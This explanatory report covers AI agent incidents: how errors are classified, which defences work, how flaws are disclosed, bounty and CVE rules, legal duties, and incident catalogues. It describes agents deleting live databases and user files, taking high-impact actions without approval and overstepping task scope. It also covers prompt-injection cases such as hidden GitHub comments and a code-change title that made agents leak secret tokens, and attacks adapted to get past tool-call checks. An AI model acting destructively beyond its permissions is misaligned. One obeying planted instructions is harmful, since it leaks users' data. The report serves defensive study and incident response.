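If a clerk's check costs €2 and a wrong total costs €500 on average, the assistant should abstain whenever the chance of an error is above 0.4 percent. But *p* is hard to know, because a model's stated confidence may not match its actual error rate. The firm has to check a sample of answers at each confidence level and count the mistakes. A sample of a hundred totals is far too small for a threshold this low. HALLMARK's two-stage checker, which referred only its uncertain cases onward, gives the approach some support, although the checker's developers also designed the test.

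The remaining option is to have another person or system check the answer. Wang and colleagues did this when building ROGUE-AI, where no model reviewed its own work. In a trial with 26 rebuilt incidents, a reviewing model from another vendor, together with automated checks, rejected all 8 that contained a serious fault, but also 11 of the 18 sound ones. In a separate trial, the check for details that were not in the original report caught 66 of the 80 sentences the researchers had planted. These trials involved test software, not invoices, but they suggest that a second model can find many errors if the firm has the resources to recheck a lot of correct work.

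A second check helps more when its errors are independent of the first reader's. If the assistant misreads 2 percent of totals and the checker misses one error in five, whatever the invoice, 0.4 percent of totals remain wrong. If both models misread the same blurred scans, the figure could stay close to 2 percent. Comparing the total with the firm's own purchase order is safer than asking another model to read the same scan, because a blurred scan doesn't affect the purchase order.

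### Preventing mistaken actions

Of the 72 ROGUE-AI incidents that did real harm, 23 involved an agent acting on the wrong target. Another 21 involved a high-impact action that a human process would have restricted or sent for approval. Wang and colleagues recommend keeping the credentials for live systems in an account that the agent cannot use, and requiring a person's approval for payments and destructive commands. With separate credentials, an agent that confuses a test database with the live one gets an error message instead of deleting customer records.

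Access control of this kind allows or denies access to each resource. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) recommends adding data labels as well, since an agent with legitimate access to both a mailbox and the web can still move data from one to the other.

Rules can also cover the changes an agent makes to records. In *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*, Summers, Mohammed and Wu (2025) propose that databases enforce such rules themselves. One of their example rules allows a new user's status to change from "created" to "verified" and blocks any other update. An accounts database could block an invoice from being marked as paid unless someone had approved it. The rule would apply whether the agent was confused or hijacked. Their prototype added almost no time to most queries in a standard database benchmark, but they did not test it with agents.

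Reversible operations limit the damage when prevention fails, but the agent must not control the means of reversal. At DataTalks.Club, the automatic backups disappeared along with the database. A copy the agent makes itself can also be worthless. In one incident that Wang and colleagues rebuilt, Apple's iCloud had moved a user's files online and left empty placeholders on the computer. The agent copied the placeholders and then deleted the originals. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code each repeated this in all three sessions.

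A safer design would move deleted files to a folder the agent cannot empty, or hold payments for a day before releasing them, but neither measure would help with a leaked document.

Warnings act before the agent takes the harmful step. Wang and colleagues tested them on 7 to 11 replications per model, choosing ones in which the model had already done harm in at least two of three sessions. Most of these replications had no attacker. The researchers changed one thing at a time and reran the sessions.

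| Change | Sessions with harm, by model |
|---|---|
| None | 85–98% |
| Neutral note after each tool reply | 83–98% |
| Note stating the hazard but not its consequence | 58–82% |
| Rule restated in the user's message | 67–80% |
| Safe method available but not mentioned | 67–100% |
| Safe method named in the task | 17–60% |
| Note stating the hazard and its consequence | 1 of 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, up to 62% for the others |

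Telling an agent what its next command will destroy is a much stronger fix than reminding it of a general rule, such as a code freeze. In the Replit replication, the full warning was that the tests delete the production database. The neutral note had the same length and position, so the improvement must come from the warning's content. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still did harm in 58 percent of sessions when the note included the hazard but not its consequence.

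The main limitation of warnings is that someone has to know the hazard before writing one. A firm that has replayed an incident knows the hazard and can attach a warning to the tool involved, but this protects against a repeat more than against a new kind of accident. How well warnings work also depends on the model. Of the 42 sessions in which no edit to the harmful step stopped the agent, 37 came from Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

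### Four kinds of defence in ROGUE-AI

About half of the ROGUE-AI replications also ran with defences taken from the original reports or the vendors' repairs. For some of them, Wang and colleagues wrote an adapted attack, designed with knowledge of the defence. The table totals the results for the five models.

| Kind of defence | Examples | Harmful sessions | With an adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
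| Instructions or labels for the model | A rule in the system prompt, markers around outside text | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Checks on tool calls | Lists of permitted actions, narrower credentials, spending caps | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| User confirmation | A simulated user approves or refuses | 0 of 135 | Not tested |
| Data-flow tracking | Labels by origin, sometimes with other defences | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |

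Confirmation and data-flow tracking allowed no harm in the standard tests, but each kind of defence ran on a different set of replications, so small differences between the rows mean little. All three failures of data-flow tracking under adapted attacks involved Gemini 3.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

Checks on tool calls failed in the most sessions under adapted attacks, usually because a check matched the form of an action and the attack reached the same result in another form. Checks on the property that matters hold up better. In one replication, a tool's description changed after the user had approved the tool. Harm followed in 15 of 16 sessions when the approval was for the tool's name, and in none of 16 when it was for a digital fingerprint of the description, which code compared at every call.

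Confirmation can reduce task completion. GPT-5.6-luna completed 7 of 27 tasks with confirmation, compared with 94 of 234 with no defence and 18 of 27 with data-flow tracking. Perhaps the agent stopped and waited, or the simulated user refused a step that the task needed. The other four models completed a larger share of tasks with confirmation than with no defence. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 21 of 27 with confirmation and 154 of 234 without any defence. These figures suggest that the effect of confirmation on task completion depends heavily on the model, but they do not show that confirmation helps, because the replications differed.

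The simulated user was also unusually careful, approving only what the task had asked for and never getting tired. Costa et al. and Summers et al. both warn that people who face constant requests stop examining them. Even an attentive user could miss value substitution, since the payment on the screen is one they requested. The confirmation message would have to show the account number next to the one on file and flag the difference.

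### Fixes that serve several classes

A firm that can afford only one or two fixes may prefer those that address more than one class of error. The table shows what each fix can reasonably be expected to do.

| Fix | Corrupted output | Control hijacking | Value substitution | Mistaken action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-flow tracking | No effect | Blocks it | Blocks it if the rules cover values | Blocks it only if it breaks a rule |
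| Fewer tools, separate credentials | No effect | Limits the damage | Little effect if the task needs the tool | Limits the damage |
| User confirmation | Little effect | Stops it if the user notices | Stops it if the user checks the value | Stops it if the user notices |
| Comparison with an independent record | Catches it | Little effect | Catches it | Catches wrong payees and amounts |
| Reversible operations | Help if the user's own step is reversible | Undo deletions but not leaks | Help if payments wait | Undo deletions and delayed payments |
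| Hazard warnings | Little tested | Little tested | Little tested | Reduce it in some models |

The most worthwhile fix for the invoice assistant is probably to compare every payment with the purchase order and the supplier file. That check would have caught the misread total, the swapped account number and the payment to Alder Paint. It would not have stopped the forwarded invoices, so the firm also needs to restrict outgoing mail.

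A firm that misclassifies an error pays for a repair that doesn't work and loses more money when the error recurs. Suppose an analyst finds a suspicious sentence in an email and blames it for the misread total. The firm installs strict data-flow tracking, which stops the assistant from finishing much of its ordinary work. The misreadings continue, and each one like the first costs another €13,320 until the supplier refunds it. Blaming an injection for the Replit deletion would have been similarly wasteful, because filtering out hostile instructions doesn't stop a test suite from sharing the live database.

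The opposite mistake can be more dangerous. If the analyst treats the forwarded invoices as the assistant's own error, the firm might add a warning and improve its backups. Neither would remove the attacker's route into the mailbox, and backups can't recall invoices that have already been sent. While the cause is unknown, the firm should cut the agent's permissions at once, because this limits the damage from either a hijack or a mistake and is easy to reverse. The more expensive choice between tracking and warnings can wait until the firm has replayed the incident and found which would have helped.

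## Deciding who must be told and when

Fixing one firm's agent does not protect other firms that use the same product, or help people who have already acted on a wrong answer. The firm may therefore have to tell the vendor, the authorities, the people affected and eventually the public. The timing depends on the kind of error, because publishing the details of a hijack can help other attackers, while a wrong answer keeps doing harm until someone corrects it.

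### Coordinated disclosure

Security researchers usually practise **coordinated disclosure**, which means telling the vendor about a flaw privately and publishing it after a fix or an agreed delay. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which govern the main public list of software vulnerabilities, describe the common elements of disclosure policies but do not require any particular policy. The finder makes a reasonable attempt to reach the vendor and sends a good report. Neither side publishes anything during an embargo, while the vendor works on a fix. They then coordinate the publication date, and an advisory explains the flaw to users.

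Public disclosure is often delayed because an attack can be repeated. If an email makes one firm's assistant forward its invoices, the same wording will probably work on other firms with that assistant, and anyone who reads it can copy it. But customers who haven't heard of a flaw can't protect themselves, for example by removing the assistant's send tool, and secrecy protects them much less if attackers are already using the flaw. Many finders therefore decide in advance how long they will keep a flaw secret. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives vendors 90 days to fix one.

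Time limits on embargoes are especially important for prompt injection, because agents may never reliably ignore hostile text. Vendors can close a particular route, such as the image address that carried data out in EchoLeak, but an embargo that waits for a complete fix could last forever. Anthropic's policy of May 2026 asks finders to coordinate timing and to reveal nothing until the company gives written permission, and it sets no deadline. A finder who accepts such terms should ask for a date at the start.

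### Correcting a wrong answer

Much less of this practice applies to a wrong answer. When Cursor's support bot stated a login policy that didn't exist, there was no exploit to withhold. Customers needed to hear that the policy was false, even if nobody could yet explain why the bot had produced it.

Delay causes measurable harm in such cases. If the owner of the support bot with the wrong refund policy kept quiet for 90 days while the vendor looked into the cause, about 90 more people would lose money. The owner should correct the answer first and investigate afterwards.

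A correction has to reach the people who believed the false answer, whereas a security advisory goes to whoever maintains the software. If the firm can identify the affected conversations from its logs, it can write to those customers, give the false statement and the true one, and offer to reverse any loss. Otherwise, it can put a notice where the bot gives its answers, although customers who never return will miss it.

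A private report to the vendor, with enough of the log to reproduce the fault, is useful because the same model may be misleading other firms' customers.

### Wrong content that attackers can predict

Some wrong answers do need an embargo. Publishing a list of the software package names that models often invent, such as the one Lanyado registered, would warn developers, but criminals could use it to choose names to register.

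The same problem would arise if a bank's support bot regularly gave customers a web address that nobody owned. The bank would have to remove the address from the bot's answers and register it before describing the error in public. Customers who had already received the address would still need an immediate warning. It could tell them not to use any address from the bot, without repeating the specific address.

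An analyst can decide whether to delay disclosure by asking what a stranger could do with the details. The fact that an assistant once misread €1,480 as €14,800 is of little use to anyone, but if it always misreads a certain invoice layout in the supplier's favour, a dishonest supplier could exploit that. The firm should therefore keep the layout private until the vendor has corrected the fault.

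### What the reward programmes accept

Large AI companies pay outsiders who report certain flaws. The rules of these programmes affect which errors reach a security team, and all four of the main programmes favour reports of unauthorized actions over reports of wrong content.

Google started a separate programme for AI flaws in October 2025. According to OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*, qualifying attacks include an indirect injection that makes Google Home unlock a door, and one that summarizes a victim's email and sends the summary to the attacker. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* puts the top basic reward at $20,000, for attacks that change a victim's account or data in a flagship product. SecurityWeek also reports that prompt injections are out of scope, which seems to conflict with those two examples. The exclusion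 probably covers only injections that change what the model writes and nothing else.

TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* confirms that the programme does not cover hallucinations. Google directs reports of them to the feedback function inside each product. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we’re securing the AI frontier*, say this function records the user's context and the model version, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model. That is a good reason to use it, but the report reaches only Google, so a firm whose customers relied on the answer still has to tell them itself.

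Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, last revised in April 2026, pays $250 to $30,000. An injection normally earns a reward only if it affects the security of someone other than the attacker. Content errors usually earn nothing, but researchers can submit them through the same portal under the heading "AI derived harm". A separate Microsoft programme for Microsoft 365 Copilot, run for participants in a hacking event in early 2026, explicitly listed inaccurate content among the issues that typically earn nothing.

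In March 2026, OpenAI opened a safety programme for problems that may not count as conventional security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). It accepts reports of attacks in which a third party's text hijacks a user's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive data, if the behaviour recurs at least half the time. It also accepts reports of other potentially harmful agent actions if the finder can indicate plausible and material harm. The wording of this second category does not mention an attacker, so it could cover an action the agent takes by mistake.

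The 50 percent requirement keeps OpenAI from investigating flukes, but it could exclude dangerous attacks. If a hostile email works one time in five and an attacker sends ten, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent, assuming the attempts are independent. Someone who finds such an attack could still report it to OpenAI's separate security programme, since the company moves reports between the two programmes.

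Anthropic limits its programme to flaws in its infrastructure and code. It excludes hallucinations, harmful content and jailbreaks, and gives a separate email address for safety issues.

| Programme | Hijacked agent | Harmful action with no attacker | Wrong content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Accepts attacks that change a victim's data or leak it | Not among the reported categories | Excluded; goes to in-product feedback |
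| Microsoft Copilot | Accepts injections that affect someone else's security | Not listed | Usually unpaid; goes to the researcher portal |
| OpenAI safety | Accepts if it recurs at least half the time | May accept if material harm is plausible | No general category; case by case if it leads directly to harm and has a specific fix |
| Anthropic | Has paid for at least one | Not listed | Excluded; goes to a separate email address |

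Some programmes accept reports about content. 0DIN's *Program Scope*, which covers several companies' models, also separates unauthorized actions by an application from flaws that affect only a model's output. But 0DIN offers $5,000 for content manipulation, which means getting harmful or misleading material into the data a model consumes or produces. This includes an attacker corrupting an answer, but not an assistant misreading an invoice without an attacker's involvement.

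These companies have reason to exclude ordinary errors from reward programmes. Anyone can get a wrong answer from a language model, and paying for each one would bury the reports that need urgent attention. But a rejected report isn't evidence that an error was harmless, because under their rules the companies sort reports by type before considering how much money a customer lost.

### When a hijack gets a CVE record

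A CVE record gives a vulnerability a public number, so that vendors, customers and scanning software can all refer to the same flaw. Organizations authorized by the CVE Program assign the numbers, and the product's vendor often has the first opportunity. Under the rules in force since 25 August 2026, an organization should assign a number if it has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability within its scope and the flaw is or will be public. It can't base that decision solely on a product's use of AI.

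The flaw should have a security impact, such as giving an attacker more access or making a system less available. A hijack that lets a stranger send a company's mail meets this condition, but a misread total does not. Other rules narrow the field further:

- Getting past an inherently imperfect detector is not normally a vulnerability in itself. A finder who evades an injection filter should also show what the agent then did.
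- Products that were never publicly available should not receive numbers. A firm that built its own invoice assistant would have no CVE record to publish, however bad the hijack.
- A flaw can receive a number before a fix exists, which suits prompt injection.

CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists 29 records under CWE-1427, the weakness that most directly describes prompt injection. The newest record dates from 11 November 2026. One record, CVE-2026-123653, concerns the open-source program DeepSeek-Reasonix. A function that finds documents for the program's memory let outside text into the model's prompt, and the title of the published exploit refers to command execution. Versions up to 2.52.0 have the flaw, and version 2.53.0 fixes it.

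The 29 records can't serve as a count of hijacks, because not all of them describe one. The newest describes a user who can make a chat assistant reveal its hidden instructions, which is a leak but not an action against anyone else. An older one, which CIRCL lists as CVE-2024-3303, is closer to a hijack, because an attacker could use injected text to extract a private discussion from GitLab, a platform for software projects. Some hijacks are also missing from the records, because MITRE directs analysts to classify many indirect injections under other weaknesses.

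Vendors sometimes fix a hijack without creating a record. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describes how the researcher Aonan Guan attacked three agents that work with GitHub. In one attack, Guan put instructions in the title of a proposed code change. Anthropic's security review agent followed them and posted secret credentials in a public comment. In another, Guan put the instructions in an HTML comment that GitHub's Copilot agent could read but people could not see.

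Anthropic rated its flaw 9.4 out of 10, paid $100 and added a warning to its documentation. GitHub paid $500 and Google an undisclosed sum. According to The Next Web, none of them issued a CVE record or a public advisory, so customers still on an older version might never learn of the risk. Under the current CVE rules, which took effect later, a vendor in the programme should disclose a vulnerability and assign it a CVE number when other parties need to act on it. Those parties seem to include customers on an old version. If a flaw is already public and the vendor refuses to assign a number or does not answer within 72 hours, a supervising organization has to decide whether a vulnerability exists.

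The CVE record will usually name the agent, not the model inside it. NVIDIA argues that CVE records should generally cover applications and frameworks, because a model's statistical tendencies, such as memorizing data, are not vulnerabilities by the CVE Program's definition. According to CVE Board minutes, the programme's AI working group takes a similar view, that most problems arise in applications of models. A firm with a hijacked assistant should therefore contact the assistant's vendor first and let the vendor involve the model's developer.

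### Legal reporting duties

Reporting duties under the main laws depend mostly on what happened to people, property or data, and much less on why the agent failed. The table covers the duties most likely to matter for an agent incident in the EU or California.

| Law | Who reports to whom | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system to a national authority | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or disrupted critical infrastructure |
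| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to the EU's AI Office | Serious incident | Without undue delay |
| California's SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Organization in charge of the data to its data protection authority, and to people at high risk | Personal-data breach | 72 hours for the authority where feasible; without undue delay for the people |
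| California's data-breach law | Business to affected residents | Someone acquires certain unencrypted personal data without authorization | 30 days |

An incident's consequences trigger both duties under the AI Act. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. If a patient died because an agent gave the wrong dose, the incident would be serious whether the agent misread a chart or followed a planted instruction, and the hospital would not have to show that an attacker was involved.

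The duty under Article 73 arises once the provider establishes a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The provider therefore needs some evidence that the system contributed to the harm, but it does not need to establish which kind of error occurred.

Article 73 has little practical effect so far. It was due to apply from August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An assistant that only lists and pays suppliers' invoices would probably not count as high-risk anyway. Article 55 has applied since August 2025, but only to developers of the most capable models.

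California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Three of its four types of critical safety incident require actual harm: death or injury from theft of or tampering with a model's weights, death or injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

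The remaining type depends on the model's conduct and doesn't require anyone to have been harmed. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the behaviour shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An ordinary hijack or wrong answer would fall well below all of these thresholds.

The GDPR is the law an ordinary firm is most likely to encounter. It defines a personal-data breach as a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorized access. Whether an incident qualifies depends mainly on what happens to the data, although there must also be a security failure. Accidents count, so an agent that deletes customer records by mistake can cause a reportable breach with no attacker involved. A firm need not notify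 the authority if the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk.

California's breach law applies only if someone acquires the data. A hijacked assistant that sends customers' account details to a stranger could trigger it, but an agent that only deletes them would not.

### Liability for wrong content

An organization may have to pay for a wrong answer even when no law requires it to report one. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia, Canada, heard a case about a chatbot on the airline's website. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It said customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied afterwards, but the airline refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel.

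Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal answered that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. The airline also pointed out that the chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another.

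To prove negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was misleading, that it had failed to take reasonable care, and that reasonable reliance on the statement had caused a loss. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. It decided this without finding out why the chatbot gave the wrong answer, and Air Canada had offered no information about how the chatbot worked.

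Cause could still matter in a different case, because a company might argue that it had taken reasonable care if an attacker had planted the false policy despite sensible precautions. The decision does not bind other courts, but it gives firms a financial reason to correct wrong answers quickly. A company that knows its bot is misleading customers will find it much harder to argue that it took reasonable care with the next customer.

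### Working through the forwarded invoices

Suppose the firm whose assistant forwarded its invoices is in the EU and uses a commercial product. At 9 a.m. on a Monday, an employee finds the messages in the sent folder. The invoices include the names, home addresses and bank details of 40 freelancers. The firm blocks the assistant from sending mail and saves the logs.

The invoices have reached a stranger, so the firm already has enough reason to treat the incident as a personal-data breach. It should not wait for a replay to prove that the hostile email caused the forwarding. The 72-hour notification period ends at 9 a.m. on Thursday, and the GDPR allows a firm to send an initial notice and add details later.

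| Recipient | When | What the firm sends | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant's vendor | Monday | The raw email, relevant logs, version numbers and steps to reproduce the attack in a test mailbox | The freelancers' data |
| Data protection authority | By 9 a.m. Thursday | The kind of data, the approximate number of people and records, the likely consequences, the measures taken and a contact | The exact wording of the attack, unless the authority asks |
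| Freelancers and other suppliers | As soon as the firm knows whose invoices left | Which invoices went out and when, and a warning about fraud | The exact wording of the attack |
| Other users and the public | After a fix or the agreed date | How the attack worked, which versions it affected and what users should do | Personal data |

The GDPR requires the firm to notify the freelancers if the breach is likely to put them at high risk. Someone with a real invoice and real bank details could impersonate a freelancer convincingly, so the firm should probably assume the breach meets that threshold. The requirement doesn't cover suppliers that are companies, but they face the same fraud and should receive the same warning.

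The vendor may ask for 90 days before anyone publishes the attack. The firm can agree without delaying the notices, because it can tell a freelancer that the invoice has leaked without revealing the hostile email. If the vendor learns that attackers are using the email against other customers, it should immediately warn all its customers and suggest a stopgap, such as switching off outgoing mail. A CVE record would be appropriate when the flaw becomes public, since customers would need to update or change their settings.

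The misread total would involve far fewer people. The firm would ask the supplier to return the extra €13,320, check other payments based on the assistant's lists, and send the invoice and the wrong answer to the vendor as product feedback. Even if the invoice had come from a freelancer, the misreading would not have disclosed or destroyed any personal data, so the firm would probably have nothing to report to the authority.

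### Mistaken actions

A mistaken action may not fit either the security channel or the content channel, because the agent has done more than give a wrong answer but there may be no flaw an attacker could exploit. Vendors can also regard the action as the user's responsibility. Anthropic, for example, states in its policy that Claude Code can modify every file in its working folder when a user lets it accept edits automatically. If other software then runs one of those files, Anthropic does not consider this a vulnerability.

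Among the four programmes, OpenAI's category for other harmful agent actions is the clearest route for reporting. The CVE rules may offer another. They define a vulnerability partly as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a security policy, and under them default settings with surprising and poorly documented security effects should count. The shared database in the Replit deletion might have qualified, because Lemkin did not know about it. But the organization assigning the CVE number would have to decide whether losing records through an agent's routine work was a security problem or only bad design.

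A firm that is unsure where a report belongs can send it to both the security team and product support, and describe the incident as a harmful action with no known attacker. It should also tell whoever lost data. Students whose homework disappeared from DataTalks.Club needed to know whether to submit it again, however the vendor classified the failure. If the lost records contain personal data, the 72-hour limit may also apply.

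Firms usually have little reason to delay publication, since a warning that an agent may delete live systems when it uses an old state file helps other users avoid the same accident. An exception is a mistake that an attacker could trigger deliberately. If an agent deletes a folder whenever it finds a file with a certain name, anyone who can send it that file can cause the deletion, so the firm should follow coordinated disclosure.

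### What a useful public report contains

A public report should let other users work out whether the same thing could happen to them. A CVE record is a good starting point because it must include at least one product that is or may be affected and the type or cause of the flaw, and it should include the fixed version. For an agent, readers also need the answers to the four classification questions and a list of the agent's tools and permissions. The report should state who was harmed, or that researchers only demonstrated an attack.

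Vendors can publish before they are certain of the cause. Ezell and colleagues describe an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI explained publicly that several changes had each looked beneficial but might together have caused the problem. Other developers could learn from that explanation even though it was only a hypothesis. A report on a hijack should be equally open about its evidence, including whether anyone has replayed the incident with and without the hostile text.

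Anyone who leaves the wording of an attack out of a report should say so in the report and give a date for publishing the rest. They should also correct the report when they learn more, as the CVE rules recommend for vulnerability records.

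## Counting incidents by class

Incident statistics also rely on public reports. Researchers, victims and vendors publish for different reasons, so a count of reports partly measures who had a reason to publish. In one catalogue of agent incidents, following untrusted instructions is the most common cause overall, but it accounts for almost none of the harm recorded outside tests and demonstrations.

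### The Agent Incident Registry

Kumar and colleagues froze their registry for analysis on 5 September 2026, when it held 487 records of events disclosed since 2022. They had searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press, and merged 115 duplicates out of 602 candidates. Each record needed a source that the curators could open and a quotation from it that established the event. The statistics exclude another 52 leads that did not meet this requirement.

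A record must also involve something specific to agents, such as tool use, retrieval or delegated authority. Kumar and colleagues leave out deepfakes, audits of biased output, and jailbreaks that produce only text without a concrete security or safety failure. They count multiple reports of one event as one record, and do the same for an entire attack campaign, however many people it harms.

Every record has a code for who acted. Realized harm means that a real party suffered a consequence.

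| Who acted | Records | With realized harm |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | 380 | 124 (33%) |
| Someone else, with the AI system as the target | 69 | 29 (42%) |
| A person, relying on the AI's output | 36 | 31 (86%) |
| No one; the source only drew out a response | 2 | 0 |

The 36 records in which a person acted come closest to corrupted-output errors. The 380 records in which the agent acted are a mix of hijacks, value substitutions and mistaken actions.

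How an event became public predicts realized harm much better than who acted.

| Route to publication | Records | With realized harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt in the wild | 110 | 92 (84%) |
| Failure without an adversary | 92 | 87 (95%) |
| Responsible disclosure of a flaw | 199 | 2 (1%) |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 (3%) |

Overall, 184 of the 487 records (38 percent) involve realized harm, but this share depends on the mix of routes. If researchers had published twice as many disclosures and demonstrations with the same results, the share would have been 24 percent, even though the agents would have been no safer.

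A single publisher can also shift the result. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, 24 percent involve realized harm. One independent research site supplied 75 of those records, none with realized harm, and leaving them out raises the share to 31 percent. Leaving out the ten largest sources raises the share to 40 percent.

Differences in the mix of routes can also make autonomy look more dangerous than it is. In the same 336 records, the share with realized harm rises from 8 percent for simple assistants to 54 percent for fully autonomous systems. But only 7 of the 83 assistant records are attacks in the wild or failures without an adversary, compared with 33 of the 59 records for autonomous systems. When Kumar and colleagues gave each group in the full catalogue the same mix of routes, the shares were 42 percent for assistants and 45 percent for autonomous systems. Some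 groups are too small for a reliable adjustment, so autonomy may still matter.

Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells agent-security products, a conflict of interest that could have affected which events they collected and how they coded them. One curator made or settled the original labels, and a second person could see those labels while reviewing them. Readers can at least check individual records against the quoted sources.

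### ROGUE-AI's catalogue

For ROGUE-AI, Wang and colleagues collected 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. Of these, 199 qualified for replication because the researchers could verify them, the agent's own choice of action had caused the harm, and recreating them would not require training a model. The most common cause was an agent following untrusted instructions, which occurred in 82 of the 199 (41 percent). The next most common were unchecked authority (taking a high-impact action that a human process would have restricted) and goal overreach (leaving the scope of the task), with 27 incidents each.

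The share of prompt injections varies with the type of evidence. Researchers demonstrated 89 of the incidents as attacks on real products, and 76 of those were prompt injections. Another 72 incidents caused harm in the wild. Only 2 of those were prompt injections, and 62 had no attacker. The remaining 38 came from vendors' evaluations and threat reports.

Much of this gap probably comes from what researchers choose to demonstrate. A researcher can write a hostile email, show that it works and publish the result, and the vendor may pay for the report. Researchers gain less by showing that an agent sometimes deletes the wrong folder, since most of the bounty programmes have no category for it. Accidents usually become public when a victim complains, after real harm has occurred.

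The 41 percent therefore reflects research interests more than the harm agents do. But the 62 incidents without an attacker don't establish that 86 percent of real harm is accidental either. In the registry, by contrast, 44 of the 81 records of realized harm by agents based on generative AI are attacks in the wild, and 34 are failures without an adversary.

Different rules for including incidents could explain some of this disagreement. Wang and colleagues exclude cases where an agent did what a malicious owner wanted, and they count ten attack campaigns from threat reports separately from harm in the wild. The registry includes adversaries' misuse of agents, and its 44 attacks in the wild are not all hijacks, since they can also involve malicious components or ordinary software flaws.

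The registry's subtotals imply that 44 of its 92 failures without an adversary involved physical machines that do not use generative AI, so those 44 provide little evidence about language-model agents.

Growth over time is just as hard to interpret. In ROGUE-AI's catalogue, incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in January to October 2026, while incidents with an attacker rose only from 50 to 59. Agents may have become more error-prone, more people may have used them, or journalists may have started looking for such stories.

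### Hijacks that nobody reports

Successful hijacks may be missing from the catalogues because they are harder to notice. A developer whose database disappears will look for the cause, but a firm whose assistant copied its mailbox to a stranger still has every message, so it may have no reason to investigate. A firm that discovers a leak may tell only the regulator and the people affected.

The possible size of this gap can be put in a formula. Let *N* be the true number of incidents of one kind, *q* the chance that such an incident reaches the catalogue, and *n* the number in the catalogue, so that *n* is roughly *N* × *q*. With *h* for prompt injections and *m* for incidents without an attacker,

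*Nₕ* / *Nₘ* = (*nₕ* / *nₘ*) × (*qₘ* / *qₕ*)

Among incidents that caused harm in the wild, ROGUE-AI lists 2 prompt injections and 62 incidents without an attacker. The two kinds would be equally common in reality if an incident without an attacker were 31 times as likely to be catalogued. A difference that large is possible if most stolen data is never traced to an agent.

One way around the reporting problem is to search for the attacks themselves. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched 142.7 million GitHub issues, proposed code changes and comments for text that the site hides from human readers but an agent receives. One bug report for Google's Gemini command-line tool looked ordinary on the page, but a hidden comment contained instructions for the project's agent to encode a secret access token and store it under a name that resembled the agent's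 normal output.

The researchers found 43 attacks, or about one in 3.3 million items. More than half targeted agents run by the project's own maintainers, and 19 tried to steal secrets. When the researchers replayed the attacks offline on five models, one small, fast model carried out about eight of them (19 percent). No model carried out any after the researchers removed the hidden comments.

This is some evidence against a large number of unnoticed hijacks through hidden text on GitHub. But the study covers only public items, and email is private and easier to aim at a particular victim. The study also counts attempts, and an offline replay cannot show whether the original agents complied.

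The study also shows that automated counts can mislead. After the researchers had removed text copied from projects' own templates, the classifiers labelled 1,019 items as attacks, but manual review confirmed only 32 of them. The classifiers had labelled the other 11 attacks as attempts to influence what an agent writes. Most of the 2,281 confirmed cases of hidden text for AI agents were harmless, and two-thirds were projects coordinating their own agents.

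Accidents go unreported too. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a developer who asked Claude Code to set up cloud systems for a small dataset. The agent chose an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month without warning the developer, who found out six months later from a $2,400 bill. Many users would pay such a bill without reporting it publicly.

### Why neither catalogue can rank the classes

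Even a complete list of incidents could not show which error is more likely, because neither catalogue records total use. Ten hijacks would be alarming in a thousand sessions but very rare in a billion. Kumar and colleagues warn against using their counts to estimate how often agents fail or to compare vendors. In ROGUE-AI's catalogue, Anthropic's products appear in 53 incidents and Microsoft's in 11, but Wang and colleagues think such differences probably reflect the size and openness of each company's user base.

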